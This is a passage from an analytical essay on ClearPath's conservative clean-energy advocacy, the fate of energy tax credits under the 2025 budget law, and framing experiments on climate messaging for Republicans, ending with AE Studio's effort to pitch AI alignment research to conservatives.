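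The 2025 change to 45Q, which ended the tax code's preference for storing carbon dioxide without producing oil, is the critics' best evidence. Earth Track (2026), a group that tracks energy subsidies, points out that an oil producer using captured carbon dioxide now collects both the full credit and the profit from the oil, while a company that only stores the gas gets the credit alone. Analysts quoted by Oil & Gas Online (2025) calculated that the larger credit for oil producers lowers the break-even price of this oil from $28 a barrel to $16. RegFollower, a tax news site, reports that Barrasso proposed the change. He had also helped to write the 2018 credit.

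This could have happened without anyone buying ClearPath's support. Powell (2021), in *Testimony of Richard J. Powell*, told a House committee that ClearPath received "zero funding from industry". Outsiders can't check this because ClearPath doesn't name its donors. But ClearPath's argument already suited the companies' interests, since fossil fuel sellers tend to like any policy that avoids making their product more expensive.

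45Q also puts the cost on taxpayers. Paying $85 for each of the 22 million tonnes captured in 2023 would cost about $1.9 billion a year, for half a percent of emissions. Capturing a tenth of emissions at that rate would cost about $37 billion a year. GAO noted that a carbon price could achieve the same reduction at less cost to the government, though petrol and electricity would cost more. In *Episode 15* of his climate podcast, Jacobs described ClearPath's long-term goal as zero emissions by 2050, and it is hard to see 45Q paying for that.

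Supporters answer that no stronger federal policy had Republican votes. Faison told the Senate in 2019 that bipartisan work on innovation was "the only chance" for the country to play a significant role in solving the problem. This is a persuasive defence of the 2018 and 2020 laws. Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House, a carbon price had no chance of passing, and even Whitehouse, one of its strongest advocates, supported 45Q. Critics would have to show which emissions cuts the credit displaced, and none were on offer in those years. Psychologists have tested whether easy policies reduce support for harder ones, but that research is more about voters than about these two votes in Congress.

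The reply works less well for the rest of ClearPath's work. Whitehouse voted for the credit and kept asking for a carbon price. Powell told MIT Technology Review that a carbon tax was "a very difficult sell", but he also argued against it on the merits, saying that it mostly pushes power companies from coal to gas. He called 45Q "a pretty rich incentive", conceded that it might be too small to get existing plants to install capture equipment, and proposed to see how far it brought costs down and then "reevaluate". Democrats raised the credit from $50 to $85 in 2022 without a single Republican vote, so part of ClearPath's favourite policy now comes from the kind of partisan law it had argued was unnecessary.

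Congress had also passed an emissions mandate with Republican votes, in the same December 2020 package as the Energy Act. The mandate, a refrigerant measure that had sunk Murkowski's bill that spring, requires the country to cut its use of hydrofluorocarbons to 15% of a baseline level by 2036. These gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide. Thomas reported that industry was already moving to alternatives. Powell and colleagues praised the measure as perhaps the largest climate provision in the law.

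This supports both sides of the argument. Republicans accepted a legal limit once companies had a replacement to sell, roughly as innovation-first advocates would hope, which suggests that cheaper capture equipment could one day make a limit on carbon dioxide possible too. But someone would still have to ask for that limit, and ClearPath has spent a decade telling Republicans that mandates are the wrong approach.

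## The 2025 budget law as a test of which clean-energy policies last

One argument for asking Republicans only for what they will accept is that the resulting policies would last longer. A modest policy that both parties support could do more over 20 years than an ambitious one that the next Congress repeals. Powell (2021) made this argument to the Senate Budget Committee on ClearPath's behalf, and predicted that "partisan, economy-wide spending efforts" would fail the "political sustainability test". He also thought government support should end once a technology could compete, and objected to permanent subsidies for wind and solar power.

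Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 with no Republican votes, using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The act combined clean-energy tax credits with large grant and loan programmes. Three years later Republicans controlled Congress and used the same procedure to rewrite it. The 2025 budget law, called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed the House by 218 votes to 214 and the Senate by 51 to 50, according to the World Resources Institute's *The Republican Budget Bill Will Hurt the U.S. Economy* (2025).

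### What Congress kept and what it cut

Under the 2022 law, a company that built a power plant with no greenhouse gas emissions could choose between two tax credits. One paid about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for ten years, and the other repaid 30% of the cost of building the plant. Wind farms and nuclear reactors got the same terms. The 2025 law kept both credits but gave wind and solar a much earlier deadline. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026) and *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

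| Technology | Credit under the 2022 law | After the 2025 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wind and solar | 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 30% of cost | Only if construction began before 5 July 2026 or the plant produces power before 2028 |
| New nuclear plants | 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 30% of cost | Full credit if construction begins before 2034, partial credit in 2034 or 2035 |
| Geothermal power | 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 30% of cost | Same deadlines as new nuclear |
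| Storage, such as batteries | 30% of cost | Same deadlines as new nuclear |
| Existing nuclear plants | A separate credit for their electricity | Kept |
| Carbon capture | 45Q, a payment per tonne | Kept, with a higher rate for oil recovery and other uses |

All of these credits except the oldest wind and solar ones now exclude companies with certain ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The same law moved up the deadline for clean hydrogen plants from 2033 to 2028 (U.S. Congress, 2025).

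Congress's tax committee expected the 2025 law's changes to the two main electricity credits to save about $152 billion between 2026 and 2033. It expected no savings from the credit for existing nuclear plants and an added cost of $10.9 billion from the carbon capture credit. In 2023 the committee had estimated that repealing the 2022 law's provisions for those two credits would save more than $50 billion, so Republicans gave up substantial savings to keep them.

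Powell was right that a later Congress would attack the partisan law, but his test doesn't explain which parts survived. The credit for existing reactors passed without Republican votes in 2022 and survived almost unchanged. Wind and solar had a better record of bipartisan support. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that before 2022 the two parties had always extended the wind and solar credits together, so by Powell's reasoning those credits should have been among the safest.

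### What ClearPath and other Republicans asked for

ClearPath asked for more time for technologies it had long promoted. The bill the House passed in May 2025 covered nuclear plants only if construction began by the end of 2028. ClearPath Action wanted a later date because it expected work on some designs to start in the early 2030s. It also wanted similar treatment for geothermal power. The final law gave both until the end of 2033.

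On 3 July ClearPath Action welcomed that result, along with equal 45Q rates and new lending powers for the Department of Energy. The law ends solar and wind incentives early, but ClearPath Action wrote that it "continues solar and wind incentives through 2027" and raised no objection. ClearPath now tells investors that the changes "have settled the debate".

A group of 21 House Republicans (2025) defended a wider set of credits in a March 2025 letter to Jason Smith, the chairman of the House tax committee. They argued that companies had planned around ten-year credits, and that ending them early would waste investments and raise household bills. They praised Trump's "energy dominance" agenda and energy innovation, and didn't mention climate change or emissions. Dan Newhouse, whom ClearPath's super PAC had helped in 2024, signed the letter.

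A month later four Senate Republicans (2025), including John Curtis, another beneficiary of that super PAC, asked their leader not to repeal the credits wholesale. They wanted him to judge each credit by whether it brought in factories, lowered bills and protected companies that had already invested. Another group of House members used the national-strength argument, telling Smith that China was expanding its energy supply to serve its geopolitical ambitions and that the investment and production credits were vital to keeping America ahead, according to a Reuters story on radio station Y94's website.

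After the House passed its bill, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate to "substantially and strategically" improve the energy provisions (Brugger 2025, *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits*).

The letters had little force. *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* (Siegel and Bikales, 2025) reports that the March signers had warned they might oppose the budget bill. But one of them, Buddy Carter of Georgia, soon said, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger, 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*). All 21 voted for the final bill, which would have failed if two of them had voted against it.

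### What the MIT study measured

Lily Bermel's study, published in July 2026, estimates how much of the expected shift to clean electricity will still happen. She used the Energy Policy Simulator, a model from the research group Energy Innovation that projects what power companies will build and run under given costs and policies. She compared a scenario in which the 2022 law and the Biden administration's pollution rules for power plants stay in place with one in which the 2025 law applies and those rules are gone. She counted the new clean capacity and the emissions cuts since 2021 in each scenario and averaged the comparison over 2025 to 2035.

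The second scenario kept 74% of the new clean capacity and 67% of the emissions reductions. Solar farms kept 80% of their expected new capacity and batteries 83%, but onshore wind kept only 47%. These are averages, and the gap between the scenarios widens quickly. By 2035 the power sector's emissions are 119% higher in the second scenario than in the first.

The technologies that ClearPath worked to protect contribute almost nothing to the 74%, so the figure is less favorable to ClearPath than it first appears. The model assumes they will cost too much, so it adds no new nuclear capacity and only 0.3 gigawatts of geothermal power by 2035 in either scenario. Wind, solar and batteries make up practically all the new capacity, and companies build them because they are cheap or because states require them. Bermel found that the remaining credits "barely move clean capacity in the model". Most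 of what the study counts as preserved would probably have been built with little help from those credits.

The largest emissions cuts in the first scenario came from the pollution rules, which pushed nearly all coal plants to close by 2035. Those rules included limits on greenhouse gases, a type of mandate ClearPath opposes.

Because Bermel changed the credits and the rules together, she could not say exactly how much damage each change did. She also started counting in 2021, so plants built before the 2025 law count as preserved, and she acknowledged that starting in 2025 would lower the percentages. The model leaves out the recent surge in electricity demand and the administration's obstruction, such as the Pentagon reviews that were holding up about 29 gigawatts of wind power in June 2026. It also leaves out agreements by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that support more than 20 gigawatts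 of nuclear power. Bermel expects real construction to fall below the model until 2028 and is less sure after that.

In July 2025 Rhodium Group, a research firm, calculated that the law would cut new clean capacity by 53 to 59% between 2025 and 2035, a gloomier estimate than Bermel's 26%. Part of the difference probably comes from the starting year. In *Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026), a review of many models, Bistline and colleagues reported that the 2022 law was expected to roughly double emissions cuts by 2035, which means about half the cuts would have come without it. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, but if the baseline is about 50%, 67% is a modest achievement.

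None of these models can show why Congress kept a credit, or whether the next one will.

The best argument for the surviving credits concerns their effects after 2035 and outside America. Hart, in *A Year Later, Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act Has a Clean Tech Silver Lining*, argued that they could do more for the world's climate than the credits Congress cut. Wind and solar are mature, so building more of them in America hardly changes what they cost in the countries where most future emissions will come from. Advanced reactors, geothermal power and long-duration energy storage are expensive now but could become much cheaper as companies build more of them. If Americans pay for the costly early plants, poorer countries might be able to afford the later ones, as happened with solar power about a decade ago. Hart pointed to Fervo, a geothermal company that raised billions of dollars on the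 stock market in May 2026 and seems to be preparing to build 80 to 100 plants.

This is a more careful version of Faison's argument about Asia, and it may well be right about geothermal power. The overruns at Vogtle and NuScale's rising prices make it less convincing for reactors. Bermel, who also wants more of these technologies, thinks tax credits are a poor way to get the first plants built. Developers need certainty about revenue before they can borrow, so she prefers cheap government loans and guaranteed purchases of electricity.

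### Why these credits survived

ClearPath's explanation is that its kind of policy lasts. Its *Clean Baseload Power* calls clean baseload power, meaning plants that can run around the clock, "A Politically Durable Energy Agenda." Harrell credited "strong bipartisan support" that had begun under Republicans and continued under Biden. Republicans had backed nuclear power and carbon capture long before 2022, and both did well in 2025, but it is less clear that how people described them made the difference.

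The same arguments failed for other technologies. The letter-writers used innovation, jobs and competition with China to defend credits that Congress then cut back. Hydrogen is as immature as any technology ClearPath supports, yet Congress cut five years from its credit. The principle of "markets over mandates" should also have protected wind and solar credits. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, made this point at a hearing in April 2026. He said the old credits treated all technologies alike, and "They were voluntary, there were no mandates."

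Cost explains part of the pattern. Ending the wind and solar credits early saved a great deal because companies were building so many wind and solar farms. Hardly anyone was about to claim the credit for a new reactor, so keeping it cost little. But cost can't explain why the credits for carbon capture and existing nuclear plants survived, since those are a significant expense.

Industry support is a more likely reason for those two. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed repealing the incentives for carbon capture, according to Inside Climate News' *Some Republicans Defend Clean Energy Tax Credits from Trump Administration Cuts*. The article cited an estimate that the credit could cost taxpayers $800 billion over 18 years, with much of the benefit going to fossil fuel companies. Congress still made the credit more generous. Geothermal power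 also has support in the oil industry because it uses similar drilling technology, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) pointed out. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who used to run a fracking company, publicly defended the geothermal credits.

New factories in Republican districts explain why members signed the letters better than they explain the result. Siegel and Bikales reported that the 2022 law had brought billions of dollars of investment to the March signers' districts. Solar manufacturing had grown especially fast, so a Congress that wanted to protect factories had good reason to protect their customers too. It kept the credit for making solar and battery parts, at roughly half its previous cost, but ended the credit that helped people buy solar panels.

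ClearPath's website says Republicans cut the provisions that did not add reliable power to meet rising demand. Republicans were certainly concerned about demand, and a plant that runs at night is more useful than one that doesn't. But if speed matters, the law should have treated solar well. Bermel found that once a project has its grid connection, solar farms and batteries can be ready in the two years it takes to build a data centre, while nuclear and geothermal plants take one to four years longer. The *CEBA Statement on Passage of One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, from the Clean Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies with that demand, thanked Congress for supporting nuclear power, batteries and geothermal energy. It also regretted the end of the wind and solar credits "when we need all energy options". ClearPath, which Powell had left to run the association, did not express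 that regret.

The best explanation is that Trump and many Republicans dislike wind and solar power in particular. Days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to enforce the new deadlines strictly. In the order, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff quotes, he called ending "handouts to unreliable energy sources" vital to "energy dominance, national security" and economic growth. Only months earlier, members of his party had used the same national-strength argument to defend clean energy.

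ClearPath may still have affected the details. The Senate moved the nuclear deadline from 2028 to the end of 2033, as ClearPath Action had asked, although Wright and several governors had asked for this too. ClearPath's longer campaign may also have given Republicans some kinds of clean energy they could protect without embarrassment. Faison had not included wind and solar among these since 2016. This probably helped nuclear and geothermal power, but it also meant that the best-known conservative clean-energy group was not defending the technologies that companies were actually building.

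### Research budgets and cancelled grants

Research should be the easiest thing to defend with an innovation argument. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds energy ideas that are too risky for private companies. In 2021 Powell proudly told senators that Congress had raised its budget by 52% since 2014. The Trump administration talks about the agency in similar terms, promising in the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) that it would help "unleash American energy innovation".

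Congress then gave ARPA-E $350 million for 2026, 24% less than the year before, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending. For 2027 the administration asked for $200 million and a House committee approved $300 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). House Democrats have taken up the innovation argument. E&E Daily's *House Dems release plan for energy technology investments* (2025) describes a plan to expand ARPA-E and copy its model, while the House Republicans' spending bill would have cut the agency sharply.

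Congress resisted the worst of the cuts. For 2026, the administration sought to reduce funding by 74% for the office that supports research on renewable energy and efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawmakers cut solar research by 31% and wind by 27%, and raised geothermal research by 27%, as the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* reports. They had also favored geothermal over solar and wind in the tax law.

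Carbon capture did much worse in the 2026 spending bill than in the tax law. The bill took about $3.5 billion of unspent money from programmes for capturing carbon dioxide and moving it by pipeline, and gave $3.1 billion to the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program. The Senate approved the package by 82 votes to 14, according to Nuclear News' *Congress passes new nuclear funding* (2026). ClearPath supports both nuclear power and carbon capture, and the innovation argument applies to both, so it can't explain why Congress cut one to fund the other.

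The Department of Energy went further without asking Congress, offering $525 million to strengthen the coal industry and planning to take $350 million of that from carbon capture programmes. Coal plants could use the money for upgrades without installing capture equipment straight away, according to another article in the Federation of American Scientists series.

Political revenge explains only some of the department's grant cancellations. Axios' *Energy Department scuttles $3.7B in clean-energy projects* (2025) reported that the department called the awards it ended in May 2025 "not economically viable". One was for a cement plant in Mitchell, Indiana, a state that had voted for Trump. According to NRDC's *Six Months Later*, the plant would have captured about two million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A further list of about 300 projects, many in Republican areas, later circulated in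 Congress, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *The High Cost of Retreat*. Latitude Media reported in 2026 that the status of most of the cancelled projects was still unresolved.

Much of this money came from the 2021 infrastructure law. It proved less safe than the tax credits in the Democrats' party-line law a year later, although by Powell's test the Republican votes for the infrastructure law should have made it safer. The most likely reason is that officials can cancel a grant or delay payment, whereas a company that meets the conditions can claim a tax credit until Congress changes the law, although the Treasury can make that harder. By December 2025 the department had paid out less than 5% of its clean-energy money from the infrastructure law, leaving plenty that officials could still stop.

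Tax credits therefore seem to last better than grants, regardless of the arguments used to promote them. But ClearPath is premature in calling the debate settled. These credits have survived one change of party control, in a law that passed without any Democratic votes. A company that hopes to start building a reactor in 2033 has to count on four more Congresses keeping them.

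## What experiments show about framing climate policy for Republicans

Future Congresses are more likely to keep a clean-energy policy if Republican voters like it, or at least don't object to it. Social scientists have spent years testing how to win those voters over, usually with survey experiments. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group a different text to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text probably caused the difference.

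Confident advice about framing inspired much of this work. McCright (2016) quotes writers who thought Americans would respond to talk of competitiveness, leadership, ingenuity and innovation. Faison was telling Republicans something similar that year.

### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

Inglis's hunch that people deny a problem because they dread the solution has some experimental support. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested it in *Solution Aversion* with four studies, some experimental and some correlational. In the best-known experiment, some participants read about taxes or government regulation as a remedy for climate change, and others read about new technology promoted through the free market. They then said whether they thought the world would warm as much as climate scientists expected. According to IFLScience, a science news site, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast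 after reading about regulation, compared with 55% after reading about the free market.

The remedy has no bearing on how much the world will warm, so it shouldn't have affected the answers. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell told Duke Today in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014). In a study about crime, Campbell and Kay also found the same kind of motivated doubt among people with liberal views on gun control.

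A 33-point gap is very large for a short text to produce, which is a reason for caution. It is also unclear whether the free-market remedy made Republicans more willing to accept the science or the regulatory one made them less willing. Some participants may have used the question about warming to express their opinion of the remedy. Nobody seems to have published a stand-alone replication of the experiment since 2014.

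Belief in climate change and support for climate policy go together. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked Americans whether they believed in climate change and whether they supported either cap and trade or a carbon tax that left total taxes unchanged. Belief statistically accounted for about 40% of the variation in support among the 433 Republicans and about 15% among the 458 Democrats. This was a correlation, and they acknowledged that disliking the policy might cause the disbelief, as solution aversion predicts, rather than the reverse.

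If solution aversion is real, ClearPath was right to change the policy it asks Republicans to support, not just the wording, at least as a way of getting them to admit the problem. They might still oppose a limit on emissions, because someone who accepts the forecast when the remedy is new technology may well reject it again when the remedy is a cap.

### The same policy with different reasons

Other researchers have kept the policy the same and changed the reasons given for it. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Each participant read a text that justified cutting greenhouse gases by a particular benefit. One text described the usual benefit, a lower risk of climate damage, and others described economic gains, stronger communities or better health. The researchers then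 measured participants' support for climate policy and their willingness to change their own behaviour and to be active as citizens on the issue.

The alternative reasons made very little difference. None of the average effects was statistically significant, and they showed no consistent pattern across Democrats, Republicans or people who doubted that climate change was serious. In one experiment the alternative reasons seemed to lower the doubters' support for policy, though that could have been chance. Bernauer and McGrath deliberately copied parts of an earlier experiment by Bain and colleagues, which had found more promising results for reaching people who deny climate change, but they could not reproduce its result.

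They suggested that participants have already heard most of the arguments before an experiment begins. Years of news, political speeches and conversations with friends have shaped their opinions, and people tend to seek out information that agrees with what they already think, so one more paragraph about green jobs changes little. They expected framing to work better on people who know little about a subject or have no strong opinion on it.

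A null result can also mean that the experiment was too small. Bernauer and McGrath divided 1,664 people between two experiments and several texts, so they could easily have missed an effect of two or three percentage points, but they are very unlikely to have missed a gap close to the size of the one Campbell and Kay found.

The two findings are compatible, because Campbell and Kay varied the proposed remedy and asked people about the science, while Bernauer and McGrath varied the justification and asked about the policy. Together, the findings suggest that Republicans care much more about what a climate policy would do than about how it is promoted. That fits the failure of cap and trade despite talk of green jobs.

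Bernauer and McGrath advised governments to keep presenting climate policy mainly as a way to reduce climate risk, because money and public attention are limited and other justifications had no proven advantage. Later evidence makes this advice look more reasonable for Republicans, even though they have heard the climate argument and mostly rejected it.

### Larger tests and smaller effects

The most careful test so far is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar et al., 2026), published in Nature Climate Change in February. The researchers first tried to reproduce the effects of three famous messages on 3,216 people and found limited evidence for them. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans in a single experiment, using the same questions and the same kind of audience for each. The journal had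 accepted the plan in August 2023, before the researchers had results, so it could not reject the paper for finding nothing. Campbell and Kay were co-authors, so solution aversion was probably one of the ideas tested.

Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by one to four percentage points. No message increased donations to environmental causes. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally, which counts against the theory that advocates must tailor their messages to each party.

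*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that the most effective message for convincing people the world had warmed was that scientists agree humans are causing climate change. So the ordinary climate argument still moves some Republicans, though only slightly. Robb Willer, one of the project's leaders, said he was open to concluding that psychologists "should dedicate our energies someplace else", but he and his colleagues plan to try the best messages outside surveys first.

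Their estimate fits the older literature. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, pooled 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants and found an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen person who had read a message would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the messages had no effect. Neither the type of message nor the participants' politics made a significant difference. The messages changed support for policies less than they changed belief in climate change, which is a problem for advocates because Congress votes on policies.

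Research outside the United States has found the same lack of difference between left and right. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* covers 11 interventions and 51,224 people in 60 countries. None of the interventions changed belief in climate change significantly more or less for conservatives than for liberals. Messages designed for conservatives have also had disappointing results. The replication in *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* did not support the idea that conservatives respond better to a message about restoring the past than to one about protecting the future.

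Some messages may do more to make people act than to change their minds. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) studied public, political and financial advocacy on climate. It assigned 31,324 Americans to 17 short exercises, one of which asked people to write about why protecting the environment was patriotic, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Positive messages did well, as the headline suggests. Getting people who already care to write to a senator is useful, but winning over a party that mostly doesn't care is a different task.

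### Who delivers the message

Nearly all of these experiments showed people text on a screen without attributing it to a particular person. Goldberg and three colleagues instead tested conservative speakers in real advertising, in an experiment published in 2021. The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, describes it in detail.

They picked two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's 2nd near St. Louis and Georgia's 7th near Atlanta, and randomly chose which postal codes there would get video advertisements. The videos ran on Facebook, on YouTube and across the web from 19 July to 20 August 2019. According to Grist, an environmental news site, an advertising company used statistical models to find conservatives whose views on climate fell in the middle, and showed them the videos as often as it could. The speakers were Inglis, a retired Air Force general,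 the Republican president of a centrist think tank, and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian. The general argued that climate change threatened the country, and that rising seas already affected at least 19 military bases.

The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 after it. Half of the second group had been sent the videos, an average of about seven each. Among the 540 Republicans in that group, 40% of those who had seen the videos said global warming was real, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. The share who thought humans caused it was 29% compared with 19%, and the share who thought it would harm future generations was 41% compared with 25%. The shares also rose among Democrats, from 87% to 93% on whether warming was real and from 76% to 85% on whether humans caused it.

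These effects are much larger than those in the survey experiments. One likely reason is repetition, since seven videos over a month should do more than one paragraph, and another is chance. If the 540 Republicans were split evenly, sampling error alone could shift each of these gaps by about eight points either way, and assigning whole postal codes instead of individuals probably adds to the error. The 16-point difference on future generations is therefore fairly secure, but the seven-point difference on whether warming is real could be due to chance. The researchers also picked districts where people hear both sides, and they didn't measure how long the effects lasted.

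The campaign was also meant to change beliefs about climate, not opinions on any policy. Goldberg and his colleagues acknowledged that changing people's beliefs doesn't always change their views on policy. Faison had given up a similar approach three years earlier.

The design can't show whether the speakers or their arguments caused the effect, because every video had both. Separating the two requires having different speakers give the same message. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment of this kind on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In a large, representative survey, the experiment randomly varied the description of the technology, the speaker's party (Republican or Democrat) and the speaker's occupation (researcher or podcaster).

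The speaker's party mattered most. Republicans were 10% more supportive and 34% more trusting when the speaker was a Republican rather than a Democrat. Democrats were 7% more supportive and 28% more trusting when the speaker was a fellow Democrat. Whether the speaker was a researcher or a podcaster made little difference overall and none to Republicans. Trust rose three to four times as much as support, so people can trust a speaker from their own party and still dislike the proposal.

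Studies of climate messages show much the same gap. According to *Counteracting climate denial*, a review of many studies, messages from conservative politicians and military figures made conservative students more willing to support emissions cuts. Among conservatives in general, messages from military figures increased belief in climate change and concern about it, but not support for policies to reduce emissions. At least two other experiments found no advantage for conservative speakers.

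So ClearPath probably gains something from being run by Republicans, and an environmental group would find that advantage hard to copy. But Republican voters also hear from Republicans who disagree with ClearPath. In McCright's experiment, reading a message denying climate change influenced conservatives the most. A frame that works in a survey with no opposing message may therefore have no effect once an opponent has replied.

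### When an easy policy weakens support for a hard one

Critics of ClearPath also worry that if its argument succeeded, voters might feel that a painless policy had dealt with the problem and lose interest in a costlier one that would do more. Psychologists call this crowding out. Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities tested for it in six experiments with about 4,400 people, published in 2019.

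The costly policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The painless one was a nudge, a policy that steers people without forcing or charging them. Households would get a renewable energy plan unless they asked for something else. In three of the experiments, some participants could choose only between the tax and doing nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the other three, the researchers mainly varied which policy people considered first. The table shows how many people supported the tax.

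| Participants | Tax on its own, or considered first | Nudge also on offer, or considered first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, mild description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, painful description of the tax | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 people, painful description of the tax | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 people, nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people | 61% | 43% |
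| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 people | 70% | 60% |

Participants offered both policies could have chosen both, so the nudge gave them no reason to reject the carbon tax, but support for the tax still fell. Three of the seven drops were small enough that each could have been chance, but together the drops show a clear effect. A pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just tired of approving policies. It did reduce support for expanding the social security tax when the two were offered together.

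People seem to have mistaken the nudge for a real solution. They generally rated it at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, telling people that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources brought support for the tax back up from 60% to 72%. Telling them that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes raised it to 73%. Neither piece of information hurt support for the nudge, which remained at about four in five people. Order also mattered, since considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

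The parallel with ClearPath is good but not exact. A tax credit such as 45Q also feels painless to voters because they don't see the cost, but it is a far bigger policy than changing the default on an electricity contract. Most participants in these experiments already supported the tax, unless they read a description that made it sound painful. Few Republican lawmakers support such a tax, so ClearPath had little Republican support for one to crowd out. Crowding out is a greater danger among moderates and Democrats, who might settle for research money when they could have got more.

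The results also suggest that advocates can ask for an easy policy without giving up the hard one if they are honest about how little the easy policy will do. Whitehouse did this with 45Q. ClearPath published a modest forecast for the Energy Act, but it also boasted of the act's size, and a casual reader would probably conclude that Congress had done its part.

### Testing messages about AI

These experiments all concern climate, so their results may not carry over to AI safety. Bernauer and McGrath expected framing to have more effect on people who know little about a subject and hold weak opinions. Many Republicans probably have firmer views on global warming than on whether the government should test AI systems before release, so a message about AI could move them further. A message against testing could too, and McCright's result suggests that conservatives might be particularly open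 to one from their own side.

A good experiment on AI would hold the policy constant, for example a law requiring safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. Each Republican participant would read one randomly assigned reason for it, such as better technology, staying ahead of China, protecting children or avoiding catastrophe. The researchers would vary the speaker's party separately and show some participants an opposing message. They would also need to check whether offering a weaker policy, such as more money for safety research, lowers support for the required tests. A survey finding that 60% of Republicans like "safe American AI" would not measure any of these effects.

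### Why lawmakers and their staff may respond differently

The evidence suggests that a short message moves voters' opinions by a few points at best, about as much among Republicans as among Democrats. The speaker's party matters, especially for trust, and the policy itself matters more than the reasons given for it. Surveys will keep producing results that look better. For example, *Use the right language to get skeptics to support climate action* (Giles, 2026) reports that climate-sceptical Republicans will back companies that cut emissions if they hear a business argument for doing so. But those Republicans were approving of a company's voluntary choice, and a law would be harder to sell.

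Even a real change in opinion may not help a politician. Deiseroth (2026), who used to run the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, made this point about her own side in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one*. She wrote that generic climate messages "always test well" but bring politicians little benefit, because few voters choose a candidate on the issue. In *Communicating about Climate and Clean Energy in an Age of Affordability* (Everett, 2026), which included a survey of 3,210 registered voters, the pollster likewise describes concern about warming as broad but shallow and in competition with the cost of living. ClearPath's 2016 polling on clean energy has the same weakness, because people can favour something for years without basing their vote on it.

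Congressional staff differ even more from the people in these experiments. Participants read one paragraph and answered a questionnaire, while an aide may spend days at a nuclear plant with ClearPath's staff, hear from the industry and its opponents, and then ask what the bill would mean for her boss's state and the next primary. Framing is a much smaller part of this than repeated contact with a trusted colleague. None of the experiments described here tested anything like that process.

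The policy school graduates are the most similar to staff. More than half had held a job in which they influenced public policy, and crowding out appeared among those people too. Professional experience evidently didn't keep them from overrating an easy policy, so there is some reason to expect the same from staff. But they were answering anonymously about a hypothetical choice, and nobody would hold them to their answers.

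Lawmakers also have motives that framing doesn't address. In a remark quoted by Van Boven and colleagues, Inglis said that in his first years in Congress he had dismissed climate change without looking into the science because "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it." The 21 House Republicans who defended the clean-energy credits in 2025 had arguments they were comfortable with, but they gave way to party pressure that a survey doesn't reproduce.

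ClearPath may still be right to concentrate on Washington. Republican voters trust Republican speakers, and the research that Skocpol cited suggests that public concern about climate follows what politicians say. If so, a few senators who talk comfortably about nuclear power could change Republican opinion more than advertising could. Researchers would then learn more about whether ClearPath's method works by following those senators than by surveying voters.

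## Selling AI alignment research to Republicans as a competitive advantage

AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, has made an argument about AI much like ClearPath's about clean energy. It builds products for clients and spends part of its profits on alignment research. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, has been writing about how to win conservatives over to that research, and its staff spent months in 2024 meeting with Republican offices. In February 2025 they compared alignment to clean energy, arguing that solar power spread once it became cheap and that safe AI could spread the same way if it worked better than unsafe AI.

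### Meetings with Republican offices

AE Studio had noticed how few conservatives work on AI risk. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a 2024 survey of about 375 people. Some were alignment researchers, and the rest belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and has supplied much of the funding and staff for AI safety. More than 98% described themselves as something other than conservative, so at most about seven were conservatives. People chose whether to answer, and "other than conservative" includes libertarians and centrists, but no plausible error would hide a large group of conservatives.

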